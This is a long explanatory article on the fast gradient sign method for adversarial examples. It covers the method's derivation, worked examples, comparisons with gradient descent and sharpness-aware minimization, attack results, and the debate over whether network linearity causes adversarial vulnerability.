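# One-step adversarial training as a regulariser: the method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014)

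## What problem was the method meant to solve?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all then at Google, proposed one-step adversarial training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as a way to train image classifiers and similar models. They trained a model on each example twice, first unchanged and then with a small change to the input that increased the model's error. They found this change with a single gradient computation, a shortcut they called the fast gradient sign method. They hoped the model would make fewer mistakes on ordinary data and gain some resistance to inputs altered to fool it. A year earlier, Goodfellow and Szegedy had tried something similar with five co-authors, using a much slower method.

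### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes this function in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*). The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, θ. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition, had about 60 million parameters and sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Most early experiments on adversarial training used MNIST, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet, with 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers.

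Training needs a measure of failure. The loss, J(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the label y of the input x. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. That comes to about 0.01 when the network puts 99% on the right digit and about 4.6 when it puts 1% there. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples small. This average is the empirical risk:

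R(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The word "empirical" distinguishes this average from the one people care about, which is the expected loss over all the inputs the classifier might meet. Computing the expected loss requires knowing the distribution the inputs come from, which is unknown, so training uses the average over the training examples instead.

Gradient descent lowers the empirical risk in small steps. In its stochastic form, the program picks a training example at random, works out how the loss on it would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

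θ ← θ − α · ∇θ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ∇θ J is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and α is the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back through the layers. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all 60 million parameters and takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network forwards. The same pass can continue beyond the first layer to compute the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the parameters held fixed. Every method of making adversarial examples described below depends on this input gradient, which ordinary training does not use.

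### Overfitting, and two remedies for it

A model can have low empirical risk and still do badly on new data. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that stores every training example with its label and guesses on everything else, so that it has zero empirical risk but has learned nothing. The failure is less extreme in real networks. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, point out that a large network can usually fit its training set almost perfectly with many different settings of the weights, and that almost all of those settings do worse on new data, which is called overfitting. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave the general condition for it: when examples are few relative to the capacity of the family of models, even zero training errors do not guarantee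 a small chance of error on new data.

A regulariser is anything added to training to make the model do better on data it has not seen. Weight decay is the oldest one in common use with neural networks. It adds a penalty on large weights to the objective:

R(θ) + (λ/2) · Σⱼ θⱼ²

With this term in place, every gradient step also shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight stays large only if the gradient from the data keeps counteracting the shrinkage. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explained why this helps in a linear network, the simplest case. The training examples leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and the penalty drives those to zero. If the labels contain random errors, a well-chosen λ also stops the network from fitting some of them. In a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words, they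 found that weight decay reduced the error on unseen words.

Dropout works on the network's units instead. For each training example, Hinton and colleagues switched off each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability one half, so that no unit could rely on particular other units to correct it. For testing, they switched all the units back on and halved their outgoing weights to compensate. The best published result for a standard network on MNIST, without tricks such as extra training images, was 160 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Dropout, together with a cap on the weights, reduced this to about 130, and randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, list an error of 0.94% for the best dropout network that had no preliminary training on unlabelled data. A new regulariser in late 2014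 had to do better than that, or at least add something to it.

Dropout and weight decay have since changed roles. According to *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), dropout has largely disappeared from the main training phase of large language models, because a model that passes once over an enormous dataset has little opportunity to overfit. It still helps when data are scarce or when training passes over them repeatedly. Weight decay is still in use, but according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), its main benefits are steadier training and a lower final loss. In 2014, overfitting was still a clear risk on MNIST, where Hinton and colleagues had made 3,000 passes over the same 60,000 digits.

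### Changes that should not matter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues based their definition of "slightly" on how computers store images. A digital image often uses only 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 levels of brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004, and the file discards anything finer. If an image x and its altered copy x + η differ by less than this in every pixel, the camera or file format would have discarded the difference, so they represent the same picture and there is no good reason to classify them differently.

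This argument is about each pixel separately, and so the natural measure is the max norm, ‖η‖∞, which is the largest absolute change to any single component of the input. The letter ε stands for the limit set on it. The max norm ignores how many pixels change. If every one of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit moves by 1/255, the max norm of the change is 0.004, while its ordinary Euclidean length is 0.11 and would be greater still in a larger image. (The "max-norm regularization" that Srivastava and colleagues recommend alongside dropout is something else, a cap on the length of weight vectors.)

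The precision argument covers only very small ε. In their MNIST experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25, a quarter of the whole range. They justified this larger change on different grounds, namely that the digits are practically black and white and people can still read them afterwards.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a deep network with excellent test results could give a different answer when an image was altered so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that a good classifier would at least be reliable on images very close to its training images.

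Random changes seldom expose the weakness, so Szegedy and colleagues searched for it by optimisation. They wanted the smallest change r that would make the network give a chosen wrong label l. Solving that exactly is hard, and they approximated it as follows:

1. Take an image x and a wrong label l.
2. Fix a positive number c, and look for the r that minimises c·|r| + J(θ, x + r, l), while every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes. The second is the loss measured against the wrong label, so lowering it pulls the network towards answering l.
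3. Solve this with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is an iterative method that computes a gradient at each step, here with respect to the pixels, and uses the last few gradients to estimate how the surface curves. The "box" is the permitted range of pixel values.
4. Check whether the network now answers l. Then adjust c and solve again, to find the smallest change that works.

They describe the last step as a search for the minimum c, which looks like a slip, since a larger c puts more weight on keeping r small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the step more clearly as a search for the c that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. The answer is still approximate, because a neural network's loss is not convex and L-BFGS can settle on a change that is not the smallest.

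The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. They measured each change by its root-mean-square value per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST the average ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the model, and was highest for a linear classifier with such heavy weight decay that it got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong. On AlexNet the average over 64 photographs was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image and so close to the limit of precision. The MNIST changes were well above that limit.

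Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, although their changes were about sixteen times smaller.

Adversarial examples also carried over to other networks, though unevenly. Szegedy and colleagues made examples for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and a network with two layers of 200 misclassified 6.6% of them. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the larger one. Neither network made mistakes on the original images, or on the same images with random noise of 0.1, so these errors are real transfer. Some other figures are weaker evidence of transfer. The linear classifier with heavy weight decay misclassified between 21% and 25% of the examples made for the networks with hidden layers, but it already misclassified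 21.2% of the unaltered images.

They also split the training set in half and trained networks on each half, to see whether the weakness came from the particular training images. Adversarial test digits made for a network trained on one half fooled networks trained on the other half only 5% to 8% of the time, against an ordinary error rate of about 2%. When they magnified the same changes to a size of 0.1, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time. A quirk of one network or one set of images could not easily explain these shared errors.

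### Training on them, and what it cost

If different networks share these blind spots, teaching a network the right labels for its own adversarial examples might improve it in general. Szegedy and colleagues compared the idea to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of collecting the cases a model gets wrong and training on them again. Ordinary data augmentation shifts or distorts the images in the same ways throughout training, whatever the model's current weaknesses are.

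They tested it on MNIST with the network of two 100-unit layers. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the original training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. With weight decay and no dropout, the test error was below 1.2%. A network of that size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout.

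This evidence is encouraging but weak. The gap between 1.3% and 1.2% is ten of the 10,000 test images, about what chance alone could produce, and Szegedy and colleagues themselves called the experiments preliminary. Adversarial examples made only by changing the input image did not help. The improvement came when they also made adversarial versions of each layer's outputs, kept a separate pool for each layer, and used each pool to train the layers above it. Changes to the higher layers seemed the most useful. They promised a systematic comparison for later, and they suggested but did not test another regulariser, a penalty on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input.

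A systematic comparison would have taken a lot of computation. Each adversarial example requires a run of L-BFGS for every value of c, and each run requires many forward and backward passes through the network. Training also keeps changing the parameters, so examples made against an earlier version of the network become outdated and new ones have to be generated. This is manageable with a small network and 60,000 digits, but ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and needs much larger networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) judges that the slowness of L-BFGS made adversarial training almost impossible on big datasets.

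Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that training on adversarial examples could regularise a model but was impractical for the same reason, the "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop". They added that nobody had yet shown the procedure to improve on dropout in a leading benchmark. They attributed this partly to the computation needed to generate the examples, which had made it difficult to experiment much.

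## How is the perturbation computed, and how does it differ from gradient descent?

Goodfellow and colleagues avoided the slow search by approximating the loss near an image as a linear function of the pixels. Under this approximation, the small change that most increases the loss can be computed directly from the gradient with respect to the pixels, which takes one backward pass.

### Deriving the formula

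Fix the parameters θ, an input x and its label y. Write g for the input gradient ∇x J(θ, x, y), so that gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to component i of the input (for an image, one pixel). For a small change η, the first-order Taylor approximation of the loss is

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ ηᵢgᵢ

The first term on the right does not depend on η. To raise the approximate loss as far as possible, one therefore has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and +ε. (Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as linearising "around the current value of θ", which can mislead a reader. θ does not change here, and the expansion is in x.)

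The max norm makes this easy because it limits each pixel separately. Moving one pixel by the full ε uses up nothing that another pixel could have had, so one can maximise each product ηᵢgᵢ on its own. If gᵢ is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, darkening it raises the loss, and the best choice is −ε. The size of gᵢ makes no difference to the choice, since even a pixel with a tiny derivative adds a little to the loss and costs nothing. For all the components together:

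η = ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for each positive component, −1 for each negative one and 0 for each zero. This formula is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the adversarial input is x + η.

A derivative of exactly zero is an exception, because changing that pixel does not affect the loss to first order. The best perturbation may then not be unique, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, set sign(0) to 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged.

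The permitted changes form a box around x, and FGSM moves x to one of its corners if no derivative is zero. For an MNIST image the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, but a single gradient is enough to find the one where the linear approximation of the loss is highest. At that corner the approximate loss has risen by ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ|. This quantity also helps explain in what sense the method is a regulariser.

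Implementations usually also clip each value of x + η to the valid range, such as 0 to 1, because a black pixel cannot get any darker. The derivation still holds, since each pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss, although some have less room to move.

### An example by hand

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier to try the formula on. It has two labels, +1 and −1, and computes a score s = w·x + b from the input x, a list of weights w and an offset b. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. It gives +1 the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its loss on an input with correct label y is log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ).

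Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and its correct label is y = +1. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0 and ε = 0.25.

1. The score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The classifier correctly answers +1, with a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.403.
2. The input gradient is −y · σ(−ys) · w. Here that is −0.332 · (2, −1, 0.5), or about (−0.664, 0.332, −0.166).
3. The signs are (−1, +1, −1), so η = (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25).
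4. The new input is x + η = (0.05, 0.35, 0.15).
5. The new score is 0.1 − 0.35 + 0.075 = −0.175. The loss has risen to 0.784, the probability of the right label has dropped to 46%, and the classifier now answers −1.

Changing the three pixels lowers the score by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which is ε times the absolute value of each weight. The first two changes alone barely flip the label, taking the score to −0.05. But if the third pixel also moved by 0.25 in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.075 and the label would not flip. FGSM picks the only one of the box's eight corners where the classifier gets the label wrong.

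The perturbation lowers the score by 3.5ε, so the label flips only when ε exceeds 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the loss rises to 0.533, but the classifier still gives the right answer. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label.

The linear approximation is not very accurate here. It predicts a loss of 0.694 after the step, but the true loss is 0.784. FGSM has still found the worst point in the whole box, because the loss in logistic regression depends on the input only through the score, which is linear in the input. When y = +1, a lower score always means a higher loss. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call the method exact for this model. For a deep network it is only an approximation, because the gradient can change direction inside the box.

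### What changes with a different limit

The signs in the formula come from the max norm. Suppose the limit applies instead to the ordinary Euclidean length of η. Now the pixels share one budget, and moving one of them further leaves less for the others. The sum Σᵢηᵢgᵢ equals the length of η times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when η points in exactly the same direction as g:

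η = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

This is the normalised gradient. Pixels with large derivatives move a lot and pixels with small derivatives hardly move. Lyu and colleagues give a single formula for a whole family of limits, in which ‖η‖ₚ = (Σᵢ|ηᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) may not exceed ε:

ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Setting p = 2 gives the normalised gradient. As p grows without limit, the exponent goes to zero, the factor in brackets goes to 1, and only the sign is left. At the other extreme, p = 1, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, and the best use of the budget is to spend all of it on the pixel with the largest derivative in absolute value. On the three-pixel example, a limit of 0.25 gives these results:

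| What the limit of 0.25 applies to | Change to the input | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (max norm) | (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25) | −0.175 |
| Euclidean length | (−0.218, +0.109, −0.055) | 0.127 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (−0.25, 0, 0) | 0.200 |

Only the first change flips the label, but this doesn't show that the sign step is better, because the same numerical limit allows a bigger change under the max norm than under the Euclidean norm. The FGSM change has a Euclidean length of 0.433, and a normalised-gradient step of that length would push the score further down, to −0.292. It would also move the first pixel by 0.378, well over the max-norm limit and past the black end of the scale. The best step depends on which changes are allowed, and Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because of the way images store each pixel.

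### Compared with gradient descent

Gradient descent and FGSM use the same loss and the same backpropagation algorithm, and their formulas look alike:

Gradient descent: θ ← θ − α · ∇θ J(θ, x, y)

FGSM: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

The most important difference is which variables each method changes. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe training as optimisation over the parameters, and an attack as optimisation over the input with the parameters held fixed. The minus sign in the first formula moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, while the plus sign in the second moves the input in the direction that raises it. On the three-pixel example, one step of gradient descent with α = 0.25 (leaving b at 0) changes the weights from (2, −1, 0.5) to about (2.025, −0.992, 0.533). This lowers the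 loss from 0.403 to 0.396 and leaves the image unchanged.

Gradient descent uses both the sign and the size of each derivative, while FGSM uses only the sign. Multiplying the loss by ten therefore makes a gradient descent step ten times as long but leaves the FGSM step unchanged. This difference matters most when a network is confident and right, because the input gradient is then tiny. A step proportional to the raw gradient, as in the Fast Gradient Value method listed by Wiyatno and colleagues, would hardly alter the image, but FGSM still moves every pixel by ε.

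The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) relies on the same property. Its network receives rescaled pixels, so the derivatives are with respect to the rescaled values. The code adds ε times the signs of these derivatives to the original pixels. This is valid because multiplying a derivative by a positive constant doesn't change its sign.

The numbers α and ε also have different roles, although both set the size of a step. The learning rate α is a setting of the optimiser. People choose it so that training makes progress without becoming unstable, and it doesn't limit how far the weights can travel over many steps. ε is part of the problem itself, because it defines which altered images still count as nearly the same image. One can get the FGSM result from ordinary gradient ascent by taking a very large step and then clipping each component to between −ε and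 ε. In the example, any learning rate above about 1.5 leads to the same corner after clipping, so of the two numbers, only ε affects the result.

Training by gradient descent repeats a small step many thousands of times, computing a new gradient each time, while FGSM takes only one step. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines a one-step method as one that computes only one gradient before producing its candidate adversarial image.

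Finally, the two methods differ in purpose: gradient descent is used to remove errors and produces weights to keep, whereas FGSM is used to expose errors and produces an altered input. Wiyatno and colleagues describe attacks that raise the loss as effectively "undoing training". The loss does move in the opposite direction from training, but the description is not literally true, because the attack does not change the weights. In adversarial training, an ordinary weight update then uses the altered input as a training example.

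### Two meanings of "sign"

The word "sign" has two meanings here. The plus or minus sign in front of the step determines whether the loss goes up or down. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component and discards its magnitude. These choices are independent, so θ ← θ − α · sign(∇θ J) is still descent, and x + ε · g/‖g‖₂ is still ascent without the sign function.

The step is still gradient ascent when an entry in the sign vector is negative. In the worked example, two of the three pixels got darker, and darkening them raised the loss. Chan's (2020) lecture slides from Purdue University set up the maximisation correctly but mistakenly put a minus sign inside the sign function in the solution, which would lower the loss.

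### Four uses of the same gradient

FGSM differs from ordinary training in both what moves and which way the loss goes. One can also change just one of these, which gives two more methods:

| | The loss goes down | The loss goes up |
|---|---|---|
| **The weights move** | Ordinary training: θ − α · ∇θ J(θ, x, y) | First half of sharpness-aware minimization: θ + ρ · ∇θ J / ‖∇θ J‖₂ |
| **The input moves** | Targeted one-step method: x − ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, t)), where t is a chosen wrong label | FGSM: x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)) |

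Ordinary training makes a permanent change to the weights, and every later prediction depends on it.

FGSM changes an input to increase the loss on its correct label, without targeting a particular wrong label. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, show that the input gradient of the usual loss is a sum with one term for each wrong label, weighted by the probability the network gives that label. FGSM therefore pushes the input mainly towards whichever wrong label already had the highest probability.

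The targeted one-step method aims at a particular wrong label t. Kurakin and colleagues compute the loss with t in place of the right label, then move the input to lower that loss, which is why their formula has a minus sign. Like training, this is descent, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights and moves towards a wrong answer. For t they used either a random label or the label that the network considered least likely. Wiyatno and colleagues explain why the least likely label is appealing on ImageNet, which has separate categories for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An attack with no target may only make the network confuse these two breeds of sled dog, whereas an attack aimed at the least likely label has to make it classify the dog as something like an aeroplane.

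With only two labels, the targeted method and FGSM make the same change, because lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other, but with three labels they can differ. Suppose an image has two pixels, and a linear classifier has weights (1, 0) for label A, (0, 1) for label B and (−1, −1) for label C. At x = (0.83, 0.14), with no offsets, it gives the three labels probabilities of about 60%, 30% and 10%. If A is the correct label, the gradient of the loss for A is about (−0.5, 0.2), so FGSM darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which favours B. If C is the target, the gradient of the loss for C is about (1.5, 1.2), and the targeted method subtracts the signs of that gradient, which darkens both pixels.

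### Climbing in weight space

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, came six years after FGSM and has a different aim. It is meant to reduce overfitting. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, so that a small change in the weights does little harm. They looked for parameters that minimise the worst empirical risk within a distance ρ:

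minimise over θ: max R(θ + v), over all v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ

The inner problem is the one that FGSM solves, except that the change v applies to the weights. Foret and colleagues also solve it by a first-order Taylor expansion, and with a Euclidean limit they get the normalised gradient, as the derivation above would lead one to expect. (With a max-norm limit, their general formula gives ρ times the sign of the weight gradient.) One update goes as follows:

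1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on a batch of training examples.
2. Climb: add ρ times the normalised gradient to the weights.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary descent step with the second gradient.

SAM's climb is temporary, and only the descent step permanently changes the weights. In the three-pixel example, with the ρ of 0.05 that Foret and colleagues usually use, the climb takes the weights to about (1.971, −1.010, 0.461) and raises the loss from 0.403 to 0.412. The second gradient points in the same direction as the first and is about 2% longer, so SAM's update is almost the same as that of gradient descent. In a deep network the two gradients can point in different directions, so SAM can move the weights in a different direction from gradient descent. The derivation leaves out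 a term for how v depends on θ. When Foret and colleagues included that term in an initial experiment, the results surprisingly got worse.

Each SAM update needs two rounds of backpropagation, so they allowed the networks trained without SAM up to twice as many passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, SAM still reduced the test error of a network called WideResNet from 2.2% to 1.6% in the best setting. It also reduced the error in every other CIFAR-10 comparison they reported with that network. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a more faithful implementation of the method.

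FGSM also computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas SAM perturbs the weights, which affects every image in the batch. The two methods can still have similar effects, which *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a single linear layer that turns an input x into Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the layer's output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx. The later layers receive a perturbed output in both cases, so training with one kind of perturbation might make the model more robust to the other.

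SAM makes a network somewhat more robust to attack. In one comparison, a network trained with the ordinary optimiser Adam correctly classified 76.0% of unaltered inputs, but only 3.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a Euclidean limit of 32/255. SAM raised these figures to 78.7% and 25.4% without training on any altered inputs. Adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations reached 57.5% under attack, but only 64.2% on unaltered inputs.

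## Why was one step enough to fool a network, and how much time did it save?

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues expected to be accurate enough for deep networks, though it need not be. They argued that deep networks behave much like linear functions, whose output can change a lot when every input value changes slightly. They also made the broader claim that this linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. One step could fool networks even if that claim were wrong, so it needs separate evidence.

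### Many small changes add up

If a linear score w·x has n inputs and its weights have average absolute value m, FGSM can shift the score by εmn. It moves each input by ε in the direction that increases the loss, so the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This shift grows with n, while the max norm of the change to the input stays at ε. In the three-pixel example, m was about 1.17 and the shift was 0.875. For an MNIST image with n = 784 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m.

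Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and if all the weights have size m, the typical shift (the standard deviation) is εm√n, or 7m. The FGSM shift is 28 times larger, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of pixels, 784. The ratio is somewhat lower when the weights differ in size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which gives a ratio of up to 388. A classifier can therefore cope with heavy noise and still fail on a much smaller change chosen to fool it.

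A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture.

Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. Both kinds of unit are linear except where they switch from one piece to another, so a network made of them is linear within each region of its input space. Older sigmoid units follow a curve that flattens at both ends, but people tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the middle, where the curve is nearly straight. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that all these networks would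 be too linear to withstand an attack designed for a linear model.

### The attack results of 2014

They tried FGSM on models that had never trained on adversarial examples:

| Model | Data | ε | Adversarial error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
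| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two labels. The logistic regression model got only 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. The CIFAR-10 figure used preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 there is a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the brightness range.

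In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then applied FGSM with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

These results show that one gradient is often enough to fool a network. But the changes to the MNIST images are plainly visible, and the panda example is a single image. Kurakin and colleagues later measured how often FGSM succeeds across ImageNet.

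### Counting the passes

The computation an attack needs is easiest to measure in forward and backward passes through the network. FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the input gradient. A multi-step attack repeats both passes at every step. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step. With ε measured in levels out of 255, they used 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16.

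L-BFGS needs many such pairs for each value of the constant c. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no timings for either method, so the last row of this table is only an illustration that assumes ten values of c with 50 gradients each.

| Method | Pairs of passes per image | One round of MNIST (60,000 images) | One round of ImageNet (1.2 million images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
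| 20-step attack | 20 | 1.2 million | 24 million |
| L-BFGS (illustration) | 500 | 30 million | 600 million |

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Making an FGSM example for each image takes another pair, which adds roughly as much computation as the training itself, or slightly less because it doesn't need the derivatives with respect to the weights. Under the assumptions in the table, L-BFGS would multiply the computation by about 500. An attacker would also run the network once more to check whether the new image fools it, but training doesn't need this check.

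### What one step misses

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ordinarily trained network that got about 22% of unaltered images wrong. FGSM raised its top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, to between 63% and 69% for ε from 2 to 32. An iterative attack raised it to over 99%.

That comparison exaggerates what extra steps achieve on their own, because the iterative attack also aimed at the least likely label, while FGSM has no target. Their accuracy figures allow the two changes to be separated:

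| Attack | Top-1 error at ε = 2 | Top-1 error at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 76.7% | 99.3% |

At ε = 16, taking more steps helped a little and changing the target barely helped, but doing both fooled the network almost every time. Nearly every image could therefore be misclassified after a change within the limit, and FGSM failed to find such a change for about three images in ten.

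The FGSM figures also suggest that the loss is nonlinear. If it were linear, a step sixteen times longer would raise it sixteen times as much and should fool many more images, yet the error varied by no more than six percentage points. Using one step saved a lot of computation but made the attack weaker.

### The case for linearity as the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. Part of their evidence was the success of their attack, since a method that assumes linearity should not work so well on a highly nonlinear function. Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, had suggested nearly the opposite. They thought the strong nonlinearity of deep networks might create tiny pockets of adversarial examples throughout the space of images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers.

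Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also moved one image of a 4 by different amounts forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction. The maxout network's scores for the ten digits formed nearly straight line segments, and the wrong answers persisted over long stretches, whereas tiny pockets would have produced only brief errors. The test used one image and one network, and much of the line lay far from any real digit, so the plot is better evidence about the large-scale shape of the function than about the region close to the image.

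Linearity could also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If every network roughly resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, similar changes to an input should fool them. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is much less linear because it responds strongly only near certain central points. When the maxout network and softmax regression both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong.

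The gap between these figures is decent evidence for a shared linear component. The 54.3% is harder to interpret. It is well above the 11% or so that random guessing among nine wrong digits would give, but that could be because some digits look alike, so that a damaged 4 tends to become a 9 in almost any model. The RBF network also gave the same answer as softmax regression 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that even the RBF network behaves partly linearly.

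The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images. This fits the idea that less linear models are safer. However, RBF networks do not generalise well, and attempts to train deep ones ended in high training error.

### How linear are trained networks near an image?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) later measured this directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each patch, so they could compute where a straight line from an image to an FGSM version that fooled the network crossed from one patch to the next. These lines crossed many patches. In one set of comparisons, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many patches per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

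Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the number of patches would not matter if the slope were almost the same in all of them, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. They found an average error above 250% and concluded that this falsified the central assumption of the linear explanation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) supports their conclusion. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the linear approximation of the loss was much less accurate for FGSM changes than for random changes with the same max norm.

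Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured the distance at which the linear prediction fails in seven modern image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They counted it as failing when the size of the response was off by more than about 10% or its direction had clearly turned. Along random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 brightness levels per pixel, depending on the encoder. FGSM usually moves every pixel by at least one level, so it normally ends up outside the linear region. The prediction failed at even shorter distances in the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive.

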